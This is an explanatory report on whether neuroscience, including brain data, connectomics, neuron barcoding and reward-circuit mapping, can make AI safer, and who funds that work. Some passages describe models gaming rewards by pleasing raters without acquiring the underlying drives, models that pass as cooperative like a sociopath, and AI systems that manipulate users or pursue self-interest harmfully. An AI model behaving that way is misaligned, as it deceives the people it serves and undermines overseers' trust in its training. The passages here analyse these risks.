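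| 188 neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex | CORnet-S | Adversarial attack with ε = 0.001 | 20.9% |
| 102 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex | ResNet-50 | Strong adversarial attack on photographs | 37.1% |
| 458 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex | VGG-19 | TinyImageNet-TC, a set of small test images | 9.0% |

The tests behind these large gains were mostly easy. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Random noise isn't chosen to fool the network. The study with the largest gain gave its network a front end constrained by the known biology of the visual cortex, so it is better evidence for copying an understood mechanism than for training on recordings. Most of the studies also compared their networks with undefended ones, when the useful comparison is with adversarially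 trained ones.

Mineault and colleagues made that comparison using an artificial network in place of a brain. They trained a small "teacher" network adversarially on MNIST-1D, a set of computer-generated patterns. They then trained some "student" networks only on the teacher's labels, and others to match its internal activity as well. For the matching, they measured how similar the teacher's responses were to each pair of inputs and trained the student to reproduce those similarities at each of three layers. The matching used only normal inputs.

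With the smallest training set and an attack of strength 0.16, students trained only on labels were right 45% of the time. Matching the teacher's activity raised this to 62%, and adversarial training raised it to 68%. Matching gave about three-quarters of the improvement from adversarial training, without any adversarial examples in training. This supports the idea that a network can learn robustness from another system's internal activity.

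For safety, though, the important comparison is with adversarial training, the defence developers already have. Adding matching to it gained at most one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that developers could get a similar improvement by doubling the computing power they use for adversarial training. By their figures, the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months, so the benefit from the brain data might be equivalent to less than a year of ordinary growth.

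A real brain would also be a worse teacher than the artificial one, because recordings from neurons are noisy. In a second set of simulations, on CIFAR-10, the benefit shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity. A digital twin could help by averaging out the noise over many recordings. The mouse twins of 2025 and 2026 are much larger than earlier ones, but the tests described in the previous section measured how well they predict neurons' activity, not whether they would make good teachers.

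Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust AI is "rather narrow". They are more hopeful that understanding how brains achieve robustness will inspire new algorithms. They recommend recording how brains respond to adversarial images, since existing datasets mostly cover normal ones. They also recommend comparing networks trained on neural data with the best available defences.

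### Simulated minds and cognitive architectures

Mineault and colleagues are cautious about both kinds of whole-brain simulation. They expect embodied digital twins to help neuroscience whether or not the twins make AI safer. Biophysically detailed models would be the most direct route to a human-like AI, but probably not within seven years. Scaling up existing estimates for electron microscopy, mapping a human connectome would cost $20–59 trillion. They suggest that newer optical methods might cut this to under $1 billion within ten years, if molecular barcodes remove the need for people to proofread the tracing. One of the roadmap's authors works at E11 Bio, which develops the barcodes.

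A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how a mind represents what it knows, updates it, reasons about it and acts. It consists of separate modules with defined connections, so an engineer could in principle check each module on its own. Existing architectures cover only narrow tasks, and experts spent years building them by hand. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" proposes learning one from data instead. Researchers would record people doing many kinds of tasks and train three models on the recordings. The first would predict what people do, the second would write a readable program that explains the behaviour, and the third would run such programs efficiently with limited computing power.

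The proposal is meant to capture inductive biases, the assumptions people bring to learning. Infants, for example, seem to expect objects to go on existing when out of sight. An AI system with the same assumptions might interpret instructions more sensibly and explore new situations more carefully. As evidence that the first model is possible, the proposers cite a language model that was fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology tasks and could then predict people's behaviour in many of them. They think the whole system is within reach of current technology, although the programming language alone would take as much engineering as PyTorch, the software many AI researchers use to build neural networks. This is their own assessment, and no one else in the roadmap reviews it.

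Part of the argument in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* has dated quickly. The paper proposes studying tasks on which people do far better than AI, because the gap suggests that people have an inductive bias the AI lacks. One of its main examples was ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that language models could not solve as well as people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the language model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original puzzles by July 2026. The score doesn't show that the model solves them as people do, which is what matters for the proposal, but it makes any difference harder to find. Researchers would need tasks that reveal how a system reasons even when it gets the right answer.

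### Fine-tuning AI on brain data

Developers already train AI on what people produce, such as text and ratings. This data shows what someone decided but not how, and a model can learn to give the same answers by a shortcut that fails in new situations. One remedy is process supervision, which rewards a model for correct steps as well as correct answers. It has improved mathematical reasoning in language models, but good examples of human reasoning are tedious to collect. People also can't explain some of their judgments, such as why a stranger seemed hostile.

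Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could fill this gap and describe three ways to use them. A vision or language model could learn to represent images or stories as the brain does. A language model could learn to predict a person's brain activity as they think through a problem, and then use these hidden "brain tokens" when writing its answer. A system that plans by searching through possible moves could focus on those that a player's brain activity suggests they considered. The greatest safety benefit would come from capturing states that behaviour may hide, such as malice or an intention to flatter someone.

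Good evidence supports a related method that uses behavioural data instead of brain scans. In one study, researchers collected people's judgements of how similar images were, trained a teacher model to imitate those judgements, and used it to label a much larger set of images. Vision models fine-tuned on these labels learned better from a few examples and performed better on unfamiliar images. In another study, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. A network trained to attend to the same parts relied less on fine, fragile detail and became harder to fool.

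The most promising result with brain data comes from Moussa and colleagues, who fine-tuned three families of speech models, including OpenAI's Whisper, on functional MRI scans of people listening to stories. The models became better at predicting activity in brain regions that process meaning, and depended less on the raw sound. They also improved at tasks such as recognising speech and identifying sentence types, without getting worse at phonetic tasks.

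However, better speech recognition makes a model more capable, with no obvious effect on safety. In the experiment closest to a safety application, researchers fine-tuned large language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions. The scans made no measurable difference, perhaps because the dataset was small. Mineault and colleagues say they have yet to see brain data improve a model in a way directly relevant to safety.

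Brain data also has to be worth its price. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, and by one estimate many other kinds of behaviour convey at most 10. The roadmap compares this with the rates at which brain-computer interfaces have extracted information from people:

- 6.6 to 13.3 bits per second for electrodes implanted in the brain
- 3.2 to 7.0 for functional MRI
- up to 16.9 for electrodes on the scalp, but only by a method that detects which of several flickering signals the person is looking at
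- less than 0.1 for functional ultrasound, though from a very small part of the brain

Training would probably need tens or hundreds of hours from each person, because the recordings are noisy. In the Courtois NeuroMod project, volunteers watched about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*. At the best functional MRI rate, 6.95 bits per second, 50 hours would yield about 1.25 million bits. A person could convey that much by talking for about nine hours, which costs far less than 50 hours of scanning.

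The case for brain data therefore depends mainly on information that people can't or won't put into words. Researchers also have to know what the recordings mean. They can scan people who have been told to lie, but lying on instruction may look different in the brain from lying for personal gain. The roadmap recommends testing whether existing scans improve language models at all before paying for large new datasets. That seems right, given the null result. For new data, it favours long recordings of people playing games that involve cooperation or ethical choices, such as *Diplomacy* or *Minecraft*.

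### Evolution as a curriculum

Zador proposes training AI on a sequence of tasks that roughly follows the evolution of animals. Virtual creatures would first learn to move and sense their surroundings, then to hunt and escape, then to cooperate, and finally to use tools. He hopes this would prevent "alien errors", mistakes that no animal would make, such as classifying a cow as a camel because it is standing on sand. An animal that evolved to spot predators against many backgrounds would be less likely to rely on the background.

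Each generation of creatures would pass what it had learned to the next through a "genomic bottleneck". Specifying every connection in a human brain might take 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold, so genes must encode general rules for wiring. Zador would likewise compress each trained network into a much smaller one that generates the next generation's starting connections. This compression should tend to discard quirks that help only in a few situations and preserve generally useful abilities.

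He illustrates the value of intermediate stages with a search problem. Finding one solution that depends on 20 yes-or-no choices could take 2²⁰, or about a million, checks. If four known waypoints divide the search into five stages of four choices each, it takes at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80 checks. This saving depends on knowing the waypoints, but biologists know only roughly the order in which abilities evolved, and a network might learn them in a different way from animals.

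Zador bases his safety argument on domestication. Dogs can learn to live with people partly because the two species share brain circuits for social behaviour, and he expects AI with a similar history to be easier to align. But evolution also produced animals that nobody has managed to domesticate, and his curriculum includes competition and predation. A system that learned to balance its goals in that environment might be good at looking after itself in ways that harm people. Zador lists ways to test the approach, including whether the creatures make human-like errors, but the chapter gives no results from a working version of the full curriculum.

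### The brain's loss functions

A loss function is the quantity that a system learns to reduce. Inferring the brain's loss functions could give AI developers better training goals, and work on the loss functions behind drives and rewards has become a research programme in itself. For perception and language, researchers train networks on different tasks and see which networks' activity most resembles the brain's.

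So far this has not identified the right loss function. On Brain-Score, a set of tests comparing networks with neural recordings, scores for vision stayed flat for six years while AI improved greatly at most other tasks. In one study of English speakers listening to podcasts, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain activity equally well. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the available tests are too noisy, and the networks too similar, to reveal what the brain is optimising. They recommend new datasets designed to tell the candidates apart.

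### Neuroscience methods for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside an AI system, which would let them check it for hidden problems and correct them. Their task resembles neuroscience, and some early work followed its methods closely. Researchers studying an image classifier found units that seemed to respond to curves. They tested the units with curves of different shapes and orientations, as neuroscientists had done with cells in the visual cortex, and measured which curves each unit responded to most strongly. They then built a circuit by hand that reproduced the main findings.

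Language models are harder, because most of their units respond to several unrelated concepts. Estimates of the share that respond to only one range from 0 to 35%. Neuroscientists had met the same problem and turned from single neurons to patterns across whole populations. Interpretability researchers have done something similar with sparse autoencoders, which resemble a method called sparse coding that neuroscientists use. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's internal activity x as a sum

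x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each dᵢ is a direction in the space of possible activity and fᵢ is its strength. Training keeps the approximation close while pushing most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few directions explain the activity at any moment. These directions are often easier to interpret than individual units.

Researchers can test an interpretation by steering, which means adding a multiple of one direction to the model's activity and watching what changes. Anthropic's best-known example was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept turning conversations towards the Golden Gate Bridge. The same technique might reduce flattery or the repetition of popular falsehoods. Deleting the units behind an unwanted behaviour often fails, because other parts of the model can produce it too.

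Methods that gave disappointing results in brains might work better in AI models. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that the function of 85% of the primary visual cortex was unknown, even though it is among the best-studied parts of the brain. That record is a reason to doubt that neuroscience has much to teach AI researchers, but neuroscientists have had to work with noisy recordings of a small fraction of the cells. An AI researcher can read every connection in a model, repeat any experiment, and take the model's activity on one sentence and insert it while the model processes another.

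This approach has had the clearest influence on AI safety work of any in the roadmap, but its future value is less certain. Mineault and colleagues note that neuroscientists developed many of their tools to cope with noise, which AI researchers don't have to deal with. Other tools suit recurrent systems, whose activity feeds back on itself over time, and don't transfer easily to the transformers that most language models use. Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas. They see a neglected opportunity in applying AI interpretability methods to digital twins of animal brains.

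### What the roadmap wants funders to build

Most of the approaches need more brain data than exists, so the recommendations focus on recording more. Mineault and colleagues estimate from past studies that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. If those trends continue, recordings of 10,000 neurons with electrodes and 10 million with imaging should be common by 2035. They think enough money could shorten the doubling time for electrodes to two years.

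Over the roadmap's seven years, electrode recordings would grow about 2.5-fold on the current trend and 11-fold on the faster one, while computing power for AI would grow at least 300-fold if it doubled every ten months. The curves for digital twins also showed that accuracy rises much more slowly than the amount of data. Because the quantity of brain data can't keep up with computing power, the data would have to contribute something that AI developers can't get from computing power.

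The roadmap recommends that national laboratories, focused research organisations or ambitious start-ups take on five projects:

- better electrodes and ultrasound devices for recording from animals and people
- large recordings of natural behaviour
- virtual animals with bodies and environments, which could also serve for the evolutionary curriculum
- a simulation of the whole mouse cortex using simple model neurons
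- foundation models that predict neural activity in many species

The NeuroAI for AI Safety roadmap leaves robustness, interpretability tools and tests of human-like representations to ordinary academic research. It divides the work more by cost than by likely benefit to safety. The expensive projects would mostly build tools for neuroscience, and Mineault and colleagues present faster progress in that field as a benefit in its own right. A funder interested only in AI safety would have reason to start with the academic projects, which are cheaper and could show sooner whether brain data helps.

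### Reception among neuroscientists

Neuroscientists were already interested in NeuroAI, though mostly for reasons other than AI safety. On 12 and 13 November 2024, the US National Institutes of Health held a workshop on the subject, where Zador gave the opening keynote and chaired the first session. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NIH BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop 2024 Final Program Book* (2024) includes questions for participants about how to build digital twins, collect natural behaviour on a large scale and compare brains with AI, all of which the roadmap also recommends. But the program book's stated purposes are understanding the brain, improving health and making computers more energy-efficient. It discusses ethics mainly in connection with research on people and their data.

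In August 2025, the National Science Foundation, another US government funder, supported a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, whose organisers included Jean-Marc Fellous and Terrence Sejnowski. The resulting paper, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), discusses safety mainly as a problem that NeuroAI could create. Robots and brain implants can cause physical harm. Systems that keep learning after their release are hard for regulators to certify, because they may no longer behave as they did when tested. Systems that model emotions or social behaviour could manipulate their users. The *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap proposes giving AI some of these same abilities, including continual learning and an understanding of other people, to make it safer.

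*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of the same workshop, says that academic groups can't match the computing power, data and engineers of the large AI companies, whose incentives favour improving the current kind of AI over exploring alternatives. This makes some of the roadmap's approaches less likely to be adopted than others. A company could add an interpretability tool or a fine-tuning dataset to its existing models. To use a cognitive architecture or an evolutionary curriculum, it would have to change how it builds models, and it would probably do so only if the result were also more capable.

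### People as a model for safe AI

The case for learning from brains is strongest in vision, where people are more reliable than many machines. Human judgement is a less obvious model. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people go to war, favour their own groups and use mental shortcuts that others can exploit. An AI system with human perception and judgement might not be fooled by an altered photograph but might still fall for a scam.

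The robustness experiments also address only a small part of the danger from advanced AI. Adversarial attacks work on language models and on game-playing systems that beat the best human players, so the problem extends beyond images. But a system that sees its situation accurately can still have harmful goals, and better perception might make it more effective at pursuing them. The experiments did not examine goals, and the one attempt to use brain data for moral decisions had no effect.

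Proponents can fairly reply that AI companies already train their models on human writing, including its lies and prejudices. Developers can therefore no longer avoid human flaws, but studying the brain might at least help them tell good influences from bad. The roadmap proposes copying cooperation but not aggression.

That works only if the two can be separated. The Berkeley group on prosocial AI pointed out that a system could use its understanding of people's feelings to manipulate them, so an AI that copied theory of mind would still need suitable motives. Mineault and colleagues recognise this and suggest identifying the rewards behind human social behaviour so that developers can copy the useful ones and leave out others, such as the desire for power.

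## Mapping reward circuits, and the funding of connectomics as safety work

Developers would need to know how the brain produces human drives before they could copy some and leave out others. Steven Byrnes argued in his April 2023 essay on connectomics that detailed wiring maps would help, so people worried about AI should welcome better mapping technology. His main argument doesn't require anyone to emulate a brain. In 2025, two neurotechnologists used similar reasoning to ask the US government for $150 million.

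### Byrnes's case for mapping the deep brain

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, acquires knowledge and skills within a lifetime. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the drives and rewards that shape what the rest of the brain learns to want. Hunger depends on this subsystem, and Byrnes thinks human social instincts such as compassion do too.

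A standard equation from reinforcement learning helps to show the difference:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total future reward the learner expects from its current situation s. It then receives a reward r and enters a new situation s′. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. δ measures how much better or worse things went than expected, and the learner adjusts V to reduce this error. The learning subsystem holds V, and the steering subsystem computes r. Byrnes complains that nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study how rewards change what the brain has learned, while he mainly wants to know how the brain calculates the rewards.

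Byrnes would like researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, ideally long before. If they work out the cortex first, people could start experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI before anyone knows how to make such a system compassionate. He would also like the cortex to remain mysterious for as long as possible, because a later AGI leaves more time for alignment research. He thinks the field is on course to understand the cortex first, partly because its fairly uniform circuitry is easier to understand than the hypothalamus, which is a collection of specialised parts.

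Connectomics could change the order because a wiring map provides different information about different brain regions. In the cortex, the connections mostly reflect what a particular animal has learned. Mapping them is like reading the parameters of a trained AI model, which gives only indirect evidence of the training method. Byrnes also expects more maps of the cortex to add little because neuroscientists have already published so much about its structure.

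In the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, he expects a map to show hundreds of small innate circuits, each doing a specific job in its own way. Researchers have little incentive to trace them one by one unless a disease is involved. They know a lot about the hypothalamic circuits for hunger, for example, because they are interested in obesity. Cheap connectomes would cover the circuits that nobody has had a medical reason to study.

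Byrnes is not a specialist in mapping techniques, but he has read probably hundreds of papers based on neural tracers, an older method that follows a few connections at a time, and says he would trade 20 functional MRI papers for one of them. That makes him a good judge of whether maps of the deep brain would be useful. His claim that maps of the cortex would be nearly useless to AI builders is harder to support from experience, since nobody has had a complete one to work with.

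Byrnes gives emulation as a second reason to support connectomics. He still expects brain-like AGI to come before emulation, but if complete human connectomes were already in storage by then, the gap might be small. With good secrecy and some luck, people might even have emulations but not brain-like AGI for a few years. One reader of the essay suggested that even if an emulation were too slow to run usefully, an AI system could study it to infer what people value.

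### From an essay to a federal programme

Andrew Payne, who leads the non-profit E11 Bio, made a related argument at the 2024 workshop in Berkeley. According to Rao, Payne said that connectomics could help with alignment by revealing the circuits that encode social instincts and control learning. He also thought it could support emulation, by leaving a model's builders fewer unknown values to find, and brain-computer interfaces, which could keep people involved in alignment work. He expected results within a decade if mapping could be scaled to whole mouse brains.

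In 2025 Payne and Adam Marblestone turned the idea into a policy proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which creates focused research organisations, and had commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay. The proposed Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative would map the brains of five small mammals with contrasting social lives and publish everything openly.

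Marblestone and Payne list five brains from four species, though they speak of five species. Two of the brains are from laboratory mice, one male and one female. The others are from the prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs; the tree shrew, which is territorial and more closely related to primates; and naked mole-rats, which live in highly cooperative colonies. Comparing the brains should show which circuits all the animals share and which vary with their social behaviour.

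Under the proposal, Congress would give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. About $50 million of the total would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million would cover staff, supplies and computing. A new focused research organisation would do the work, then close and hand its equipment to successor projects. Marblestone and Payne argue that companies won't pay for this because they can't capture the benefit of an open map, and that university laboratories can't easily assign dozens of engineers to one five-year goal.

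The proposed schedule is:

| Year | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install the microscopes, test the preparation of tissue, and release a pilot volume of ten cubic millimetres |
| 2 | Finish a connectome of a male mouse, annotated with the main neurotransmitters and cell types |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Add three further species and hold a public event where alignment researchers search for steering circuits |
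| 5 | Complete the datasets, open the facility to outside users who cover their costs, and plan later work with other agencies |

The schedule is very fast, and it gives no date for the female mouse. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so the second year's work is 50 times the size of the first year's pilot. For comparison, Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate brains, claims in *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* to have scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain at a rate of one cubic millimetre per month. At that rate a whole mouse brain would take about 42 years, though Eon says it is accelerating and the initiative would use different equipment.

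Payne and Marblestone also have a professional interest in the outcome. They describe the new organisation as a sibling of E11 Bio, which Convergent Research supports, and its budget depends on techniques like E11 Bio's working at scale. They disclose the connection, and people who develop a technology often know best what it can do. Still, an agency considering the proposal would want someone else to check the costs.

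### From a wiring map to a reward function

The safety case is that a finished atlas of the brain's reward structures would give AI laboratories a "reference design" for artificial motivation. Marblestone and Payne object that training language models on people's ratings changes the models' outward behaviour without necessarily changing their internal drives. They compare such a model to a sociopath who can pass as cooperative. They say mammals have several deep brain structures that issue different and sometimes competing rewards, and that these keep impulses in check and encourage bonding, parenting and play.

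To use the brain's design, an AI laboratory would first have to find the circuit behind a behaviour such as bonding, which is the step the map helps with most. It would then have to work out what the circuit computes and write that computation as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation. Finally, it would have to show that a model trained with the new rule behaves better than one trained in the usual way.

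Working out what the circuit computes requires more than a wiring map. Neuropeptides and hormones carry many of the signals in the hypothalamus, and the worm experiments showed how far such signals can depart from the wiring. The proposal includes the prairie vole for its monogamy, but biologists have long linked the vole's pair bonds partly to where its brain carries receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin. If that is right, two species could have nearly the same wiring and quite different social lives.

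Byrnes accepts much of this. He says that maps would be more useful with data on neuropeptides and their receptors, and that researchers would still need to do a lot of interpretation and probably more experiments. Marblestone and Payne promise labels for neurotransmitters and cell types, but their milestones do not include neuropeptide receptors. Adding them would be a cheap improvement if suitable antibodies exist, since the same tissue could go through more rounds of staining.

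Recordings would also help, but the deep brain is hard to reach with light or electrodes. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the size of the connectomes researchers can build and their ability to record activity across them. A programme that mapped five brains in five years would widen the gap further, giving researchers far more circuits to explain without a matching increase in evidence about what those circuits do.

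The choice of animals is another problem. Byrnes has "serious concerns" that the innate drives behind human social life differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Mice and voles, which are much more distant relatives, may share the basic mechanisms of parental care with people but are less likely to share whatever makes people care about strangers or keep promises.

Five brains from four species are also a small sample, since wiring varies between individuals even in worms. With one brain per species, or one of each sex for the mouse, researchers would struggle to tell species differences from individual ones. Once they found an interesting circuit, they could check it in more animals, which is a good argument for making mapping cheap before drawing conclusions about social behaviour.

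Mapping only the human steering subsystem would address Byrnes's concern more directly. The human hypothalamus has a volume of about 4 cubic centimetres, as much as eight mouse brains. At the $30 million per mouse brain that Marblestone and Payne expect, mapping it would cost roughly $240 million, excluding the brainstem and assuming human tissue is no harder to map. The map would also lack most of the connections that reach the hypothalamus from elsewhere, which is one reason to map the whole brain when the animal is small enough.

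Even a well-understood circuit needs inputs. A vole's brain detects a nearby mate through smell, touch and whatever its cortex has learned to recognise. A language model has none of these senses, so developers would have to decide which patterns in the model stand for a companion or a person in distress. They would then be specifying part of human values by hand, which they hoped to avoid by copying the brain.

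Byrnes also has a different kind of AI in mind than Marblestone and Payne do. He wrote in 2023 that he expected language models to level off before they could radically transform the world. He is worried about a future AGI that learns as the cortex does, which would need some source of reward from the start. Marblestone and Payne want to improve the frontier models that companies already sell. Those models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting human text, and developers use rewards to adjust them afterwards. A reward that works for an infant mammal, with years of experience ahead of it, might have little effect, or an unexpected one, on a model that has already learned from the writing of millions of adults.

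Rewards have become more relevant to language models as developers train them to carry out long tasks by trial and error. That helps the proposal, but its objection to human feedback also applies to brain-based rewards. A model trained on a reward copied from a vole could learn to collect the reward without acquiring the attachment behind it, just as a model trained on people's ratings can learn to please the raters. A brain-based reward would have an advantage if it depended on the model's internal state as well as its behaviour. Developers would have to know how to read that state, which they can work on without a connectome.

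The five-year milestones do not include training an AI system on a reward derived from a map. A laboratory could try this before anyone spends $150 million. It could derive a reward from a hypothalamic hunger circuit, for which plenty of data already exists, and use it to train a simulated animal. Comparing that animal with one trained on a reward designed by an engineer would show whether the biological detail improves anything. The Berkeley group working on prosocial AI was already close to such an experiment, without any new maps.

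### How neuron barcoding works

The cost of all these plans depends on how well software can correct tracing errors without human help. Balwit reports in *Barcoding Brains* that the fly connectome cost more than $40 million and that human proofreading accounted for about 95% of that. Software makes tracing errors where a thin fibre disappears between two slices or runs against another that looks the same. E11 Bio wants to give each neuron a label visible along its whole length, so that software can match the pieces of each neuron.

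In 2007 a Harvard team used a technique called Brainbow to make neurons produce random mixtures of fluorescent proteins, and obtained about 90 distinguishable colours. E11 Bio (2025) puts the limit of such methods at a few hundred colours. Labels made of DNA or RNA can be far more varied, but a cell doesn't contain enough of them to show its full shape. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, uses proteins because they fill the cell.

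It has five steps:

1. Researchers use harmless viruses to deliver a set of short protein tags to a living animal's brain.
2. Each neuron takes up a random subset of the tags and fills with them.
3. After the animal's death, researchers swell slices of the brain for expansion microscopy.
4. They wash the tissue with fluorescent antibodies, each of which sticks to one type of tag, and photograph it over several rounds of staining.
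5. Software reads the combination of tags at each point and uses it to join separated pieces of a neuron or split neurons that it had merged by mistake.

If each tag is either present or absent, k tags give 2ᵏ combinations, so 17 tags would give 131,072. Addgene's *E11 Bio PRISM Collection* reports more than 100,000 combinations. In a whole mouse brain, hundreds of neurons would share each combination, but this is less of a problem because the software only has to distinguish the neurons near a doubtful point. If 100 other fibres pass close by and all 100,000 combinations are equally common, the chance that at least one shares the traced neuron's combination is about 0.1%. In practice some combinations will be more common than others, which raises the chance.

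Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in a preprint, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, and reported more than 750 times as many distinct labels as multicolour methods provide. They combined the barcodes with molecular labels in the same tissue. E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology* offers the images, tracings and code for download, and Addgene, which distributes DNA to laboratories, supplies the genetic material, so other researchers can test the method. But this is still a long way from mapping a whole mouse brain, which would require the viruses to label neurons reliably in every region.

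### Whether barcodes could cut the cost a hundredfold

E11 Bio (2024) expects PRISM to make whole-brain connectomics at least 100 times cheaper. Balwit reports a target of $100 million and five years for a mouse connectome, compared with a Wellcome Trust projection of $10 billion and about 15 years. Balwit adds that nobody yet knows how much labour PRISM's barcodes will save.

Better proofreading alone could not achieve the claimed saving. If human corrections make up 95% of the cost, eliminating them would reduce it 20-fold. The remaining factor of five has to come from cheaper imaging and computing. The Wellcome figures that Schons reports support this, since imaging alone would cost at least twice E11 Bio's target for the whole job.

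E11 Bio's forecast includes savings from imaging, and light microscopes are much cheaper to run than electron microscopes. The target is therefore possible, but only if several improvements work together. Marblestone and Payne assume an even lower price of $30 million per brain. That is about 43 cents per mouse neuron, less than a two-hundredth of the cost in the recent zebrafish work. Later brains should be cheaper than the first because the equipment will already be there, but a tree shrew's brain is several times larger than a mouse's, which would offset some of that saving.

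Barcodes must also be added before death, because only living neurons can make the tags. In humans, this would require delivering engineered viruses throughout a living volunteer's brain. To produce the human connectomes that Byrnes hopes for, laboratories would probably need a safe way to do this or tracing software accurate enough to work without barcodes.

### Payments and promises

Foresight Institute has been the most explicit about funding brain emulation for AI safety. Much larger sums have gone to brain mapping for medical or scientific reasons. Some of the best-known funding figures are for money that nobody has paid yet.

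| Money | Amount | Main purpose | Status by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop awards | $6,000 in total | AI safety | Awarded |
| Foresight Institute's AI safety grants | $2–5 million a year, across several fields | AI safety and frontier science | Paid since 2023 |
| Low-fidelity mouse emulation prize | $1 million | Emulation, partly for AI safety | Announced; no sign of a launch |
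| Emulation grants and grand prize programme | $20 million | Emulation, partly for AI safety | Proposed |
| Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative | $150 million over five years | AI safety, medicine and US technological leadership | Proposed |
| NIH BRAIN CONNECTS | About $150 million over five years | Neuroscience and medicine | Grants began in 2023 |

The 2023 awards paid for preparation, not experiments. The $3,000 first prize covered a meeting to write the survey of scanning methods. The $2,000 award paid someone to write up the plan for the memory experiment and submit it to other funders. The remaining $1,000 was for an online map of brain-computer interfaces.

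Foresight Institute's regular grants are larger. Its *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* justified the emulation part on the grounds of differential technology development. According to its *Fund the science and technology of the future*, the programme has awarded $2–5 million a year since August 2023, in grants of $10,000 to $100,000. The money also goes to computer security, longevity research, nanotechnology and space, so neurotechnology receives only part of it. Over three years the entire programme would have paid out $6–15 million, at most half the price that Marblestone and Payne expect for a single mouse connectome.

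Several grantees are working on problems raised earlier in the debate. Logan Collins received a grant for X-ray imaging, which he also presented as a way to study empathy, social behaviour and motivation. Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey is modelling how a brain develops from a single precursor cell, hoping to reproduce a mature brain by simulating its growth. More recently, the institute funded Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording to work out how each neuron in *C. elegans* turns its inputs into outputs, with the aim of simulating the worm's whole brain. Earlier attempts to simulate the worm failed because they lacked this information. Grants of this kind, at $100,000 or less, can help a group get started or attract other funders, but they can't pay for a large programme of recordings.

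The mouse prize has been less successful. At the time of the 2024 workshop, Rao wrote that the Foresight Institute would launch it and publish the details in the coming months. The institute was still advertising the prize in its invitation to the 2025 workshop. By October 2026, its fundraising page and homepage listed other prizes but not this one. There is no sign that the institute published rules for the mouse prize, accepted entries or paid a winner, and it has apparently not explained why.

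The prize may have been too small to work. Participants in Berkeley estimated that a low-fidelity mouse emulation would cost at least $20 million, so a winner would recover no more than 5% of the cost. Such a prize can bring publicity to teams that already have funding, but it gives nobody a financial reason to start. The institute could have offered smaller awards for intermediate results, such as predicting a mouse's behaviour in a task absent from the training data.

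The proposed $20 million programme was meant to combine quick grants with a grand prize for emulation, and Rao's report invited donors to support it. Before its fortieth anniversary in 2026, the institute was still asking for contributions to an emulation endowment, but by October its fundraising page no longer listed one. But it still included emulation among the subjects of its grants and of its new research centres in San Francisco and Berlin.

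The Brain Preservation Foundation's Aspirational Neuroscience campaign shows that smaller awards can work. According to Carboncopies, it gives $25,000 to each of four papers that bring researchers closer to reading a memory from a preserved brain. It reserves a $100,000 grand prize for the first real demonstration. The campaign is mainly about memory and doesn't require entrants to make a case about AI, but its subject is close to the staged tests that Koene wants for emulation.

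### Who pays for maps, and why

Most of the organisations involved have several purposes, so it is hard to say how much money AI safety has attracted. Payne, for example, presents E11 Bio's technology as useful for alignment, but he also lost two grandparents to neurodegenerative disease during his doctorate and told Balwit that he wants maps to lead to new therapies. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* describes an organisation established in 2021 to make brain mapping cheaper and to improve understanding of brain function and disorders, goals that someone could support without having any view about AI.

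The Amaranth Foundation, which released the NeuroAI roadmap, likewise has interests beyond AI safety. Eon Systems is more explicit about AI, presenting emulation as a way for people to flourish alongside superintelligence. But it is generous in describing its progress, calling the fly model based on the FlyWire connectome the first digital animal, although the published version could not learn.

Byrnes doubts that Eon's emulation will work, but he supports the company's attempt to produce the connectome. The technical plan for mapping is easier for outsiders to judge, and the maps would serve his purpose even if the simulations failed. A funder who agrees with him should therefore pay for maps with good coverage of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and not count a convincing animation of an animal as a success.

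Governments fund most brain mapping, largely for reasons other than AI safety. The US BRAIN Initiative began in 2013 with several agencies, but Marblestone and Payne point out that Congress later provided dedicated multi-year funding only for the National Institutes of Health's share. That share includes BRAIN CONNECTS, which supports new ways of mapping mammalian brains. The proposed new initiative would instead fund the National Science Foundation, on the grounds that brain research also matters for American leadership in AI.

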